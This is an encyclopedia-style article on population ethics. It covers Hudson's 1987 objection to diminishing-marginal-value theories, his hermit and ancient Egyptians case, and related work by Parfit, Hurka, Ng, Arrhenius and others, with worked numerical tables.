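# Hudson's 1987 paper on the diminishing marginal value of happy people

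## The problem: total value, average value and a compromise between them

*The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, by James L. Hudson (1987), is an article in *Philosophical Studies* on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with how good or bad it is for more, fewer or different people to exist. Hudson argues against the idea in the title, that each additional happy person adds less value to the world than the one before. The philosopher Theodore Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, quotes him as granting that such a theory would be attractive because it would avoid a notorious result known as the Repugnant Conclusion. Hudson objected that every theory of this type also has the faults of a much cruder one, on which only average welfare matters.

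### Total and average

The argument uses a number for each person, called her life utility or welfare, to measure how good her whole life is for her. Sider leaves open whether this depends on happiness, satisfied preferences or something else. He sets zero at the point where a life is neither worth living nor worth ending, so any life above zero is worth living.

On the total view, one population is better than another if its sum of life utilities is greater. On the average view, it is better if its life utility per person is greater. A "population" here means everyone who ever lives, including the dead and the unborn. The average view needs this broad definition because, as Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), if only the people alive after an action counted, killing everyone except the happiest would be an improvement. Both views are about which outcomes are better.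 Combined with the claim that people ought to bring about the best outcome open to them, they become versions of utilitarianism and imply whether it is right or wrong to create someone.

The total and average views can rank two populations differently only if the populations differ in size. If they are the same size, dividing both totals by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

Suppose that population A contains ten billion people, each at +100, a very good life, for a total of one trillion. Population Z contains two trillion people, each at +1, a life only just worth having, for a total of two trillion. On the total view, Z is better. More generally, if A has *N* people at level *h*, and ε is any positive level, then more than *Nh*/ε people at level ε have a larger total. The total view therefore implies that for any population of very good lives, some much larger population of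 lives barely worth living is better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He compared Z to a vast heap of bottles with one drop of milk in each, which together might hold the greatest quantity of milk. He conceded that nobody will ever have to choose between A and Z, but he still thought that a sound principle should not rank Z higher.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* traces the point back to Henry Sidgwick, who came near it before Parfit when he saw that utilitarians should want population to grow past the size at which average happiness is highest.

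The average view avoids all this, because the average in A is 100 and the average in Z is 1, and adding more people at Z's level would not raise its average. But the view goes wrong with very small populations. Parfit imagined a world in which only Adam and Eve ever live. In Sider's version each of them is at +100, and they could create a hundred more people at +99 without any effect on themselves. If they do, the total rises from 200 to 10,100, but the average falls from 100 to about 99.02. On the average view, creating these people would make the world worse, and according to average utilitarianism it would be wrong, even though their lives would be almost as wonderful as Adam and Eve's.

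Parfit's own version has a billion billion extra people, and he separated two cases to identify what is absurd in it. If these people lived *instead of* Adam and Eve, he found it hard to believe that the result would be worse, but he saw some truth in the claim because nobody would have a life quite as good as theirs. If they lived *in addition to* Adam and Eve, nobody would lose anything, and Parfit could see no sense in calling the result worse.

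Misery is just as much of a problem for the average view. Parfit described two hells. In one, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years; in the other, ten million people suffer equally badly for fifty years less a day. On the average view, the hell with ten people is worse because each life in it is very slightly worse.

### Mere addition and the search for Theory X

Adam and Eve's choice is an example of what Parfit called mere addition: adding people with lives worth living without affecting anyone else. He also required that the difference between the groups involve no social injustice, so he pictured the newcomers on a continent that nobody else had yet reached. The average view conflicts with the Mere Addition Principle, which holds that mere addition never makes a population worse. Greaves observes in *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, that many philosophers are willing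 on reflection to give up the principle, but finds this puzzling on its face because the extra people are, if anything, glad to be alive and are hurting nobody.

One reason to give up the Mere Addition Principle is that it can lead back to the Repugnant Conclusion, even without the assumption that the total is what matters. Suppose we start again with A, ten billion people at +100, and merely add another ten billion at +55. By the principle, the result is no worse than A. If everyone is then levelled to +80, the average rises from 77.5, the total also rises, and the inequality disappears, so this looks like a clear improvement. If the two populations are comparable at all, twenty billion people at +80 must then be better than ten billion at +100. These steps can be repeated, each round doubling the population and cutting welfare by a fifth. After twenty-one rounds, some 21 quadrillion people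 are living at less than +1. Anyone who wants to keep the principle and avoid this result has to find fault with the levelling or with the way the steps are chained together.

Parfit used the name Theory X for a theory that would get all of this right, but he did not find one. It had to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and also solve what he called the Non-Identity Problem. If a fourteen-year-old girl has a baby now, she gives that child a poor start; if she had waited, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Her choice seems regrettable, yet it is not worse for the child she has, who would otherwise never have existed. The total and average views both handle this case because neither depends on whose lives are being compared. Theory X would do the same and also give acceptable answers when the outcomes contain different numbers of people.

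### Hurka's curves

The total view goes wrong when populations are huge and the average view when they are tiny, so a natural compromise is to use each where it works. Thomas Hurka (1983) proposed a theory of this type in *Value and population size*, the year before Parfit's book appeared. He started from the idea that an increase in population seems worth more when there are few people than when there are many, apart from any effect on people who already exist.

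According to Grill (2015), in the Swedish journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*, Hurka opened by noting that Leibniz, Kant and Thomas Aquinas all seem to have valued the preservation of species. In Sider's account, Hurka argues that people will go to great trouble to save the last few members of an endangered animal species simply because so few are left, and that the value of human beings may depend on their number in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Noah, who on such a view had a much stronger duty to have children after the Flood than anyone has today.

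The analogy makes the idea appealing but proves little. Someone guarding the last forty rhinoceroses may care about the survival of the species, and a species either survives or it doesn't. That concern would give no reason to think the millionth animal is worth less than the hundred-thousandth, whereas Hurka needed the value of each additional person to keep shrinking as the population grows.

He expressed it as a graph of value against population size, with a separate curve for each level of average welfare and higher curves for higher averages. Each curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens towards a limit. A world's value is the height, at its population size, of the curve for its average welfare. Such views resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. Philosophers now call them variable-value theories, a term that Spears and Stefánsson (2021),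 in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, credit to Hurka. Hudson and Sider call them compromise theories.

The limit is necessary to stop the Repugnant Conclusion, because total value can grow without bound even if each life adds less than the last. Parfit gave the example of lives that add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The contributions shrink towards zero, but their sum has no upper limit, so a big enough crowd could still outweigh anything. If the lives instead add 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum never reaches 2.

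A simple formula shows how the curves work. It is an illustration and not Hurka's own. Let the value of a population be its average welfare multiplied by

*g*(*n*) = *Kn* / (*n* + *K*),

where *n* is the number of people and *K* is ten billion. When *n* is small, *g*(*n*) is almost exactly *n*, so the value is almost exactly the total. As *n* grows, *g*(*n*) creeps up towards ten billion and never gets there.

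| Number of people | Value, everyone at +100 | Value, everyone at +1 | Added by one more life at +100, if everyone is at +100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 200 | about 2 | about 100 |
| 10 billion | 500 billion | 5 billion | 25 |
| 100 billion | 909 billion | 9.1 billion | 0.83 |
| 1 trillion | 990 billion | 9.9 billion | 0.01 |
| Limit | 1 trillion | 10 billion | 0 |

Population A, with ten billion people at +100, has a value of 500 billion. A population at +1 always has a value below 10 billion, so Z is worse than A, however large Z is. The compromise also gives the right result for Adam and Eve. If they create the hundred, the value rises from about 200 to about 10,100, just as on the total view. Between these extremes, the balance shifts gradually from total to average value as populations grow. Replacing ten billion people at +100 with twenty billion at +80 is still a gain, from 500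 billion to 533 billion. If both populations are ten times larger, the same exchange is a loss, from 909 billion to 762 billion.

This escape from the Repugnant Conclusion is incomplete. A *small* population of excellent lives can still rank below a large enough crowd at +1. With this formula, that happens to any population at +100 with fewer than about 101 million people. Parfit's wording covers only populations of at least ten billion, so it excludes such cases. Spears and Stefánsson argue that these cases matter in practice. They assume that humanity's future will be long and prosperous, and that adding someone who is very well off by present standards, such as a professor in a rich country, never makes the world worse. Variable-value theories that respect the second assumption, but not the full Mere Addition Principle, then rank a great many particular populations of very well-off people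 below crowds whose lives are barely worth living. These theories still avoid the general Repugnant Conclusion, but this result should trouble anyone who adopted them out of distaste for that conclusion.

Hurka accepted a different drawback, that adding a happy person can sometimes make things worse, and Hudson later based his argument on it.

### Parfit's objection to limits

Parfit considered limits of this type in *Reasons and Persons* and rejected them. The version closest to Hurka's caps the value that the quantity of happiness can have in any one period, such as a century, and extra lives add less and less as the total nears the cap. In an endnote, Parfit credited the suggestion to Jefferson McMahan and said that Hurka's article had influenced them both. Parfit found this version more plausible than the average view, and he thought that most people who held it would regard the world's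 population, then several billion, as already practically at the cap.

Parfit thought that even if the value of happiness has a ceiling, the badness of agony clearly does not, because one more person in torment is just as bad however many others are suffering. But even a splendid life contains some pain. Once happiness has reached its ceiling, each further splendid life adds only its pain to the balance, so a huge population of splendid lives could be worse than the present one. Parfit called this the Ridiculous Conclusion. He avoided it by counting the suffering in extra lives against an outcome only when those lives are not worth living.

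That repair leads to what Parfit called the Absurd Conclusion. Suppose that in some future one person in every ten billion has a wretched life, through bad luck, and all the others flourish. Let *L* be the most value that happiness can add in one century and *s* the badness of one wretched life, with *L* far larger than *s*. If *m* groups of ten billion live one after another, each in its own century, the total value is roughly *m*(*L* − *s*), which is excellent and improves as *m* grows. If all *m* groups live in the same century, the value is roughly *L* − *ms*, which is negative once *m* is greater than *L*/*s*. Both futures contain the same number of lives, of the same quality, and differ only in when those lives take place. Parfit could not believe that timing could make one future very good and the other very bad.

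As Sider reads it, Hurka's theory avoids this particular objection because its curves count everyone who ever lives. The formula used above also avoids a version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives without the dates, in which a good population becomes bad merely because its happy and wretched members multiply in the same proportion. Multiplying everyone leaves the average unchanged, so a good population stays good. But the formula achieves this by also limiting how much misery can count against a population. With everyone at −100, a world of a trillion people counts as only about 9 per cent worse than a world of a hundred billion, although it contains 900 billion more people in torment. Parfit considered that kind of indifference to additional suffering much less plausible than the Repugnant Conclusion.

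Parfit therefore gave up the ceiling and tried the view that lives below a certain quality add nothing to the value of an outcome, even when they are worth living. He then tried the view that no number of mediocre lives could match a single blissful one. Both views led to milder versions of the conclusions he wanted to avoid. His argument against limits had been based on their implications for misery, while Hudson's argument three years later relied only on the example of one contented hermit.

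## Hudson's argument: the hermit and the ancient Egyptians

The hermit in Hudson's example has a life worth living and never meets or affects anyone else. Sider restates the argument, citing pages 129–130 of Hudson's article, and calls it a simplified version of Parfit's problem about mere addition. The steps below are Sider's. He reports Hudson's objections but does not say which theory, if any, Hudson preferred.

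Later philosophers have not counted Hudson among the supporters of diminishing value. In *Future Generations*, Arrhenius (2000) names Hurka, Sider and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng as the people who had proposed variable-value theories. He cites Hudson only as a source for the Mere Addition Principle.

### The case in steps

Sider defines mere addition a little more narrowly than Parfit did. One person creates exactly one other, whose life is worth living; nobody else gains or loses; and the only alternative was to do nothing. Without the last condition, creating the hermit might be wrong merely because the creator had something better to do. The argument then runs as follows:

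1. Someone creates a happy hermit by mere addition.
2. On the average view, this makes the world better if the hermit's welfare is above the average for everyone who ever lives, and worse if it is below.
3. That average includes the ancient Egyptians. If there were very many of them and they lived much better than the hermit, creating the hermit was wrong. If there were very many and they lived wretchedly, it was right.
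4. It is absurd that the lives of the ancient Egyptians should make this difference, so average utilitarianism is false.
5. A variable-value theory behaves like the average view when numbers are large, so it is false too.

For example, suppose the hermit is at +50 and the only other people who ever live are a hundred at +60. Then suppose instead that a hundred ancient people at +20 also lived. The variable-value score below uses the same illustrative formula as before, average welfare multiplied by *Kn*/(*n* + *K*), but with *K* set at 10 so that a hundred people already count as a large population.

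| Everyone except the hermit | Average without and with the hermit | Variable-value score without and with the hermit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people at +60 | 60 and 59.90 | 545.45 and 545.05 |
| 100 people at +60, 100 ancient people at +20 | 40 and 40.05 | 380.95 and 381.52 |

The hermit makes things worse on both measures in the first row and better on both in the second, although his life is the same in each. The small numbers are only for convenience. With *K* at ten billion and a billion times as many people in each group, one hermit at +50 still lowers the score in the first case and raises it in the second.

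The formula also shows how the average view takes over as numbers grow. If *T* is the total welfare of the *n* people other than the hermit, their score simplifies to *KT*/(*n* + *K*). A little algebra then shows that one more life raises the score only if its welfare is greater than

*T*/(*n* + *K*), which equals the average multiplied by *n*/(*n* + *K*).

This threshold is 54.5 in the first row of the table and 38.1 in the second. For Adam and Eve at +100, with *K* at ten billion, it is 0.00000002, so adding almost any life worth living would be an improvement. As *n* increases, the threshold rises towards the average.

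### Hurka's answer and the narrow claim

Hurka accepted that on his theory, adding a happy person can make the world worse. Sider presumes that this happens because the new person moves the world to a lower curve, and the resulting drop in value outweighs what that person's welfare adds. Hurka had claimed only that his principles have more attractive consequences than the total and average principles "in a wide range of cases", which is compatible with one or two awkward results.

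The complaint goes beyond the claim that adding a happy person can never be bad, which Hurka is not alone in rejecting. Critical-level utilitarians, for example, calculate a population's value by subtracting a fixed amount from each person's welfare and adding up the results. If that amount is 55, adding the hermit at +50 makes the world worse by 5. Many people will find this harsh, but it is equally true in both rows of the table and doesn't depend on any facts about the ancient Egyptians.

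Hudson's argument is harder for Hurka to accept because it concerns what determines whether adding a happy person makes a world worse. In a note, Sider explains how to apply it to Hurka's theory. In any world where adding a happy person lowers the value, adding the same person would no longer do so if enough very badly off people had lived in the distant past. This method works against Hurka because his theory ranks worlds partly by their average well-being, which the badly off people bring down. It would fail against critical-level utilitarianism, where the past makes no difference. Sider disagreed with Hudson about compromise theories in general but found the argument against Hurka convincing.

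### The broad claim

Sider thought that refuting one theory was of little interest in itself, because there are many ways to draw curves like Hurka's. But Hudson claimed much more. In the passages Sider quotes from pages 131 and 133, Hudson says that a compromise theory "falls prey to all the objections" to average utilitarianism, and that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion does not make the theory attractive if it has to bear the "crushing weight" of those objections.

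This does not follow from the resemblance alone. In the first row of the table, the hermit changes the average by a tenth of a point. Two measures could give values within one per cent of each other for every large population, even if so small a change is a gain on one and a loss on the other. A theory can therefore approximate the average view without having the same implication about the hermit, and Sider constructed one on which mere addition is always right. The broad claim holds only if every compromise theory counts some additions of happy people as losses because of how well unaffected people lived.

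### From the Stone Age to Egypt

The Egyptians in this example seem to come from Parfit. Sider says in a note that he based the case on one of Hudson's and one of Parfit's, and Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* that research in Egyptology "cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children". McMahan (1981) had already made the same point about people in the Stone Age in *Problems of Population Theory*, a review of a collection of essays. But McMahan thanked Parfit for his help and mentioned having seen his unpublished work, so we cannot tell from the dates which of them thought of it first.

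McMahan arrived at the objection by asking whose welfare the average should include. Parfit's answer was to include everyone who ever lives, but nobody can find out the welfare of all of them. McMahan therefore considered averaging only over people whose welfare is reliably known, and showed what would happen. Suppose we can add either 100,000 people at level 5 or 1,000 people at level 50, and we know of 10,000 living people, all at level 1. The larger group would bring the average to 4.64 and the smaller to 5.45, so we should choose the smaller. Then we discover records of a million people from the recent past, also at level 1. With them included, the larger group would bring the average to 1.36 and the smaller to 1.05, so we should choose the larger.

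If we count everyone who ever lives, the answer no longer depends on which records survive, but it still depends on people who are already dead. McMahan allowed that missing information is a difficulty for any theory that judges acts by their consequences, but he objected that information about the dead is irrelevant. He thought that a child's welfare compared with that of its contemporaries might matter on grounds of equality, but that inequality between people now and people in the remote past hardly seems to matter.

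A year later, Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, described a more drastic case. Everyone so far has had a life worth 100,000 units of happiness, on a scale where the best lives today reach 1,000. Then the climate changes, winter disappears, and all future lives will contain only 90,000 units. If the average over all lives is what matters, people must stop having children and let humanity die out. Hurka called this a powerful objection to that version of the average view. He distinguished six versions, which differ in whether they sum or average across people and across times, and in which step comes first. Sider mentions that Hudson also adapted the hermit case to more complicated kinds of averaging.

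Hurka's own compromise, published the year after that, is open to much the same objection because it counts everyone who ever lives, including the ancient Egyptians. Counting everyone protected his curves from Parfit's Absurd Conclusion, but on the illustrative formula, with *K* at ten billion, the extinction result returns once more than ninety billion people have lived at 100,000.

### Separability

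The general principle behind the objection is separability. Suppose *X* is a population that our choice will not affect, and we can add either *Y* or *Z* to it. If a theory is separable, whether *X* with *Y* is better than *X* with *Z* does not depend on who is in *X* or how well they live. *Z* may be empty, so the principle also covers the choice between creating a hermit and creating nobody. The total view is separable because *X* adds the same amount to both totals, but the average view is not, because its divisor includes the people in *X*.

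Full separability would rule out diminishing marginal value. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, cite results showing that full separability, together with some other plausible assumptions, leaves only a family of additive theories. These include the total view, critical-level utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the welfare of the worse off. On all of these theories, the value a life adds does not depend on how many other people there are. Hurka began from the thought that it does, so an opponent who simply assumed full separability would be assuming that Hurka was wrong.

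Tarsney and colleagues say that someone can be troubled by the Egyptian case without accepting separability everywhere. Their example is a view that counts inequality as bad only between people who have some significant relationship, such as trading with each other or belonging to the same political community. On that view, it might be wrong to create a person who would be much worse off than everyone else in the community. This is disputable, but not absurd in the way that consulting the ancient Egyptians is.

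Hurka's analogy with endangered species also doesn't support everything his theory implies. It suggests at most that the value of a new life depends on *how many* others there are. Suppose the hundred ancient people in the table had been at +60 instead of +20. The threshold would then be 57.1, and the hermit at +50 would make things worse, even though only the ancient people's welfare has changed and not their number. Someone might well think that a rhinoceros matters more when there are few others, but it would be strange to think that it matters more when the others had miserable lives.

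### Summing the averages of separate generations

If the problem comes from averaging over all of history, one remedy is to average over shorter periods. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, proposes assigning each life to the year in which it begins, taking the average lifetime welfare for each year, and adding up the averages. In the hermit case, suppose the hermit was born in the same year as the hundred people at +60, and the ancient people at +20 were all born in one earlier year. Without the ancient people, the hermit lowers the value from 60 to 59.90. With them, he lowers it from 80 to 79.90. He still makes things worse, but the ancient people no longer affect the answer.

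Each life must be counted in its year of birth because the alternatives can make an early death count as an improvement. Grill imagines two people. One lives eighty years with a lifetime welfare of 90. The other lives either eighty years with a welfare of 50 or seventy years with a welfare of 48. If each life counted in every year that it lasted, the sum of the yearly averages would be 5,600 if both lived to eighty and 5,730 if the second person died at seventy. The earlier death would count as an improvement, although it is worse for the person who dies and does not benefit the other. To deal with years in which nobody is born, Grill suggests averaging over about thirty years around each date.

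Grill admits that a more general objection remains. It seems implausible that his life should have less value the happier his brother is. He finds this convincing for people who already exist, but less so for future people. If we set up a benefit for someone who will be born in 2207, and then learn that the population that year will be twice what we expected, he accepts that the benefit is worth only half as much as we thought. Summing over time also brings back something like the Repugnant Conclusion, as Hurka pointed out in 1982. Five billion years of people at level 1 would be worth as much as five million years at level 1,000. Grill is willing to accept this, partly because he thinks it good in itself for humanity to last.

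Tarsney and colleagues reply that the proposal avoids only the most literal form of the objection. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child lived at the same time as Egyptians across the Atlantic, whom she could neither reach nor hear about. Their welfare was no more relevant to her decision than it is to ours. The same is true of fish alive today and of aliens in galaxies too distant for any message to arrive within a lifetime. At such distances, observers moving at different speeds can also disagree about which of two far-apart births came first, so the ranking of populations might depend on how fast someone was travelling.

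Their most damaging case involves only three people. Two are born in period 1, with welfare 21 and 31, and the third is born in period 2, with welfare 11. The averages are 26 and 11, which sum to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in period 2, and all three are worse off by one unit, the averages become 30 and 15, which sum to 45. On Grill's view this is an improvement, although the same three people exist and each is worse off. Statisticians know this effect from Will Rogers's joke that when the Okies moved from Oklahoma to California, they raised the average intelligence of both states. A defender might reply that a person born at a different time would be a different person, so no individual has lost. The critics answer that, on Grill's view, it is then still better to have the worse-off child, even though this also makes everyone else worse off.

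This counts more heavily against Grill than the Mesoamerican case does, because neither the total view nor the average view has any such result. Both views are limiting cases of his method, since the average view puts everyone in one group and the total view puts each person in a separate group. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that no grouping between these two extremes is viable. Hudson said something similar about compromise theories, but the conclusion of Tarsney and colleagues applies only to theories that sum the averages of groups, and Ng's and Sider's theories do not.

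## Ng's theory: reducing the weight of numbers

Yew-Kwang Ng's theory multiplies the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives by a number that rises ever more slowly as the population grows. Ng presented it in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?* (1989), along with a proof that the theory Parfit was looking for doesn't exist. For impartial comparisons, he preferred the total view to his own formula, even though the total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

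### Why there is no Theory X

The proof combines the Mere Addition Principle with one that Ng called Non-Antiegalitarianism. Under this second principle, if two populations contain the same people, and in one of them everyone is equally well off and total welfare is higher, that population is better. The levelling step in the earlier argument from mere addition relied on the same idea.

Now take three small populations:

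- A: ten people at +100, a total of 1,000.
- A+: the same ten people at +100 and 990 others at +1, a total of 1,990.
- E: the same thousand people as in A+, all at +2, a total of 2,000.

A+ differs from A only by mere addition, so it is not worse than A. E is better than A+ because its welfare is equally distributed and its total is higher. If A were better than E, A would also be better than A+, which the Mere Addition Principle rules out. So E is not worse than A, even though nobody in E has more than +2.

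*No Theory X in Shining Armour*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Ng's own numbers, which are much larger. He starts with a billion people at a billion units each, adds a billion trillion people at 1 unit each, and then puts everyone at 1.01 units. The earlier argument needed twenty-one rounds, but Ng needs only one because the people he adds start near the bottom. He shows only that the huge population is "not worse", but he still counts this as an instance of the Repugnant Conclusion.

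### Theory X'

Ng suggested that people who can't accept the Repugnant Conclusion should give up the Mere Addition Principle. His Theory X' shows what they would be left with. The value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by

*f*(*n*) = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*^(*n*−1),

where *n* is the number of people and *k* is a constant between 0 and 1. Each extra person raises *f* by *k* times as much as the one before. The sum equals (1 − *k*^*n*)/(1 − *k*), which gets closer and closer to 1/(1 − *k*) without reaching it. The smaller *k* is, the sooner additional people stop making much difference.

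| *k* | *f*(10) | *f*(100) | *f*(1,000) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63.4 | 100.0 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 10.0 | 95.2 | 632.3 | 1,000 |

Applied to the three populations in the proof, the theory gives these values:

| *k* | A: 10 at +100 | A+: 10 at +100, 990 at +1 | E: 1,000 at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 651 | 19.9 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 996 | 1,258 | 1,265 |

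E is better than A+ in both rows because the two populations are the same size, and so have the same *f*, and E has the higher average. The mere addition makes the outcome much worse when *k* is 0.9 but better when *k* is 0.999. At the higher value, a thousand people at +2 are also better than ten at +100, as on the total view. But twenty-one people at +100 are enough to outrank any number of people at +2, so the theory still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion in its general form.

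### Ng's case for the total view

Ng thought that people find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant because they can't grasp very large numbers or because they are partial to worlds like their own. He compared three worlds. The first contains a single "utility monster" with 100 billion units of welfare, the second a billion people with 200 units each (200 billion in total), and the third a billion billion people with 0.001 units each (a million billion in total). He said that most people like the second world best, but only because it resembles ours, and that an impartial person who ranks it above the first should rank the third higher still.

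This follows only if the middle world ranks above the monster because of its larger total. Under Theory X', it ranks higher for a different reason. With *k* at 0.999999999, the middle world is worth about 126 billion, the monster 100 billion and the enormous crowd no more than a million. So the popular ranking is at least consistent, and a person could hold it without partiality, though Ng may still be right about why most people hold it.

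He also allowed some partiality, accepting that we may choose to trade off our concern for future people against our own interests. Someone could therefore agree that a larger and poorer future would be better and still decline to sacrifice their own interests for it.

### How much mere addition survives

Ng claimed that Theory X' meets all of Parfit's requirements, except that it violates the Mere Addition Principle "in less compelling cases". He argued that if *k* is close enough to 1, the principle still holds when the newcomers are not much worse off than the existing people and the existing population is not very large.

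Arrhenius doubted this. In his example, *k* is 0.99 and a billion people join an existing billion, with 75 per cent of their welfare. If the existing people are at +100, the value before the addition is 100 × 100, or 10,000. Afterwards *f* is still 100, but the average is 87.5, so the value drops to 8,750. It doesn't take a billion people to get this result. When a population doubles, the newcomers make things worse unless their welfare is at least

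(1 − *k*^*n*)/(1 + *k*^*n*)

of what the existing people have. With *k* at 0.99, 75 per cent is too little once there are 194 people.

Ng could reply that 0.99 is far too low for a world of billions. For this addition to be acceptable, *f* would need a limit of at least about 514 million, which requires *k* to be at least about 0.999999998. But then any group of fewer than about five million people at +100 is worse than a large enough crowd at +1. Arrhenius also saw that the closer *k* is to 1, the more the theory behaves like the total view and leads to conclusions like the repugnant one. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, reach a similar conclusion from estimates of how many people there will ever be.

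Arrhenius considered counting welfare in full until the total reaches some threshold and dampening it only after that. This would protect every mere addition below the threshold, but the trouble with large populations would remain. He also pointed out that no value of *k* protects the principle completely, even in a world of one person, since someone with low positive welfare could always be joined by someone with even less. This is true but not very damaging. With *k* at 0.99, adding the second person makes the outcome worse only if they have less than about half a per cent of the first person's welfare, and the loss is then minute.

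One of Ng's own examples is more damaging to Theory X'. He sent it after reading the blog post, as a further argument against the average view. In the example, 100 million people each have a welfare of 100. A change would raise all of them to 110 and add another 100 million people at 80. Everyone who already existed gains and the newcomers have good lives, but the average falls to 95, so the average view implies that the change is for the worse. Ng thought this made the average view more repugnant than the Repugnant Conclusion. Yet Theory X' has the same implication if 1/(1 − *k*) is less than about 34 million, and for any *k* it has that implication when the initial population is about three times 1/(1 − *k*).

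### The Sadistic Conclusion

If adding many happy people can make a world worse, adding one unhappy person may make it worse by less. Arrhenius named this result the Sadistic Conclusion: it can be better to add people with bad lives than to add people with good lives. He showed that Theory X' implies it with *k* at 0.9 and a world containing one person at +100:

| Choice | *f* | Average | Value |
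|---|---|---|---|
| Add nobody | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Add one person at −1 | 1.9 | 49.5 | 94.05 |
| Add two people at +1 | 2.71 | 34 | 92.14 |

Both additions are losses, but the unhappy person is the smaller one.

The philosopher Erik Carlson, whom Arrhenius quotes, doubted that this is always wrong. Suppose a large population has excellent lives. We could add one person whose welfare is just below zero, which would leave nearly everyone flourishing and nobody in great distress. Or we could add so many people with lives barely worth living that they would make up the vast majority. Carlson found it reasonable to think the second result worse. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) points out the same drawback in theories that avoid the Sadistic Conclusion, which have to favour adding the huge crowd over adding the one slightly unhappy person.

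Arrhenius suspected that Carlson's example works because we tend to think of lives barely worth living as bad for the people who live them, though by definition they are not. But he granted that the example gives some reason to distrust sweeping intuitions of this kind.

Carlson's defence is of little use to Ng, though, because it depends on every added life being close to zero. If a thousand people are at +100 and *k* is 0.99, adding another thousand at +90 would give a value of about 9,500, while adding ten people at −100 instead would give about 9,802. The theory therefore implies that adding ten people in torment is better than adding a thousand with splendid lives. Arrhenius proposed a much weaker requirement, that there be at least *some* number of people, at *some* level of misery, whose addition is never better than adding people with good lives. Theory X' fails even this, because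 whatever number of miserable people we choose, adding them to a large enough population of very happy people would hardly lower the average, while adding enough people with merely good lives would lower it much more.

### Adding misery to misery

Ng saw no reason to treat negative welfare differently from positive welfare, so the theory goes wrong in the same way below zero. With *k* at 0.99, a thousand people at −100 have a value of about −10,000. If another thousand people at −80 join them, the average rises to −90 and the value to about −9,000. Theory X' therefore counts adding a thousand wretched lives, with no other change, as an improvement.

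Parfit had already used a case like this against the average view. In his Hell Three, sadistic tyrants make almost everyone suffer, and they truthfully promise that any children people have will suffer slightly less. On the average view, people ought to have these children. Since Parfit thought this absurd, Arrhenius doubts Ng's belief that Theory X' could meet all of Parfit's other requirements. This seems right, and the objection is harder to answer than the ones about mere addition, because many philosophers are willing to say that an extra happy life can make things worse, but it is difficult to defend adding a life of agony.

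In another of Arrhenius's cases, a hundred people already exist at −50, and we can add either forty people at +100 or six thousand at +1. The first addition leaves a total of −1,000 and the second a total of +1,000. Since the average is negative after the first and positive after the second, Theory X' implies that adding the six thousand is better, whatever *k* is. The total view implies the same, but Theory X' was meant to avoid this sort of result. Changing the balance between total and average wouldn't help, because adding the six thousand gives the higher figure on both. Arrhenius concluded from cases of this kind that it was a mistake to see the whole problem as one of weighing quality against quantity.

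### A large population that nobody can affect

Theory X' averages over everyone who ever lives, so Hudson's hermit case applies to it. A theorem in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020; later published in *Ergo* as Tarsney and Thomas 2024) shows that if there are very many people we can't affect, and their average welfare is *c*, theories like Ng's end up ranking our options the same way as critical-level utilitarianism with the critical level at *c*.

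For Theory X' the reason is simple. In a very large population *f* is already practically at its limit, so only the change in the average matters. If there are *N* people at an average of *c*, and we add *m* people whose welfare sums to *T*, the average changes by

(*T* − *mc*)/(*N* + *m*).

When *N* is large enough, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, and the best option is the one with the largest *T* − *mc*. Each new person then contributes their welfare minus *c*.

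This is awkward for anyone attracted to the idea in Hudson's title. Among the people we can affect, the thousandth new person at a given level adds practically as much value as the first, because all the diminishing has already taken place in the background population. Greaves notes that critical-level theories have their own version of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which a vast crowd just above the critical level is better than any given population of excellent lives. If the critical level *c* were close to zero, the lives in that crowd would be barely worth living.

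### Would a different curve help?

Ng's series is only one way to make numbers count for less, and Arrhenius proved the Sadistic Conclusion only for that series. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, extended the result to a much larger class of theories. When everyone in a population is equally well off at level *a*, these theories give it the value

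*f*(*n*)(*a* − *γ*),

where *f* can be any positive function that never decreases and *γ* is a fixed reference level. Setting *γ* at zero gives Hurka's and Ng's theories. Setting it higher and letting *f* grow in proportion to *n* gives critical-level utilitarianism.

The formula covers only populations in which everyone has the same welfare, so the proof needs a further assumption, called the limit property. Roughly, if a fixed group is combined with more and more people at one welfare level, the whole population eventually becomes about as good as one in which everyone is at that level. Given this property, the proof shows that any theory in the class that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion and violates the Mere Addition Principle.

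If *γ* is zero, a theory like Ng's avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if *f* has a ceiling. Suppose there are already so many people at +100 that *f* has almost reached that ceiling. By the limit property, adding one miserable person gives a result at least as good as having everyone at +99. Adding a big enough crowd at +50 instead gives a result no better than having everyone at +51. The larger population can't make up the difference, because *f* has almost no room left to grow. The theory is therefore sadistic, since it ranks adding the miserable person above adding the crowd at +50, whatever the value of *k* and whichever curve with a ceiling is used.

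A theory can have the same two faults without using average welfare. Bossert and colleagues describe one that multiplies *f* by the median, the welfare of the person in the middle. It ranks three people at 1, 2 and 3 above three people at 0, 0 and 6, whereas Ng's theory counts the two groups as equally good. But it still has the limit property, which leads to both faults.

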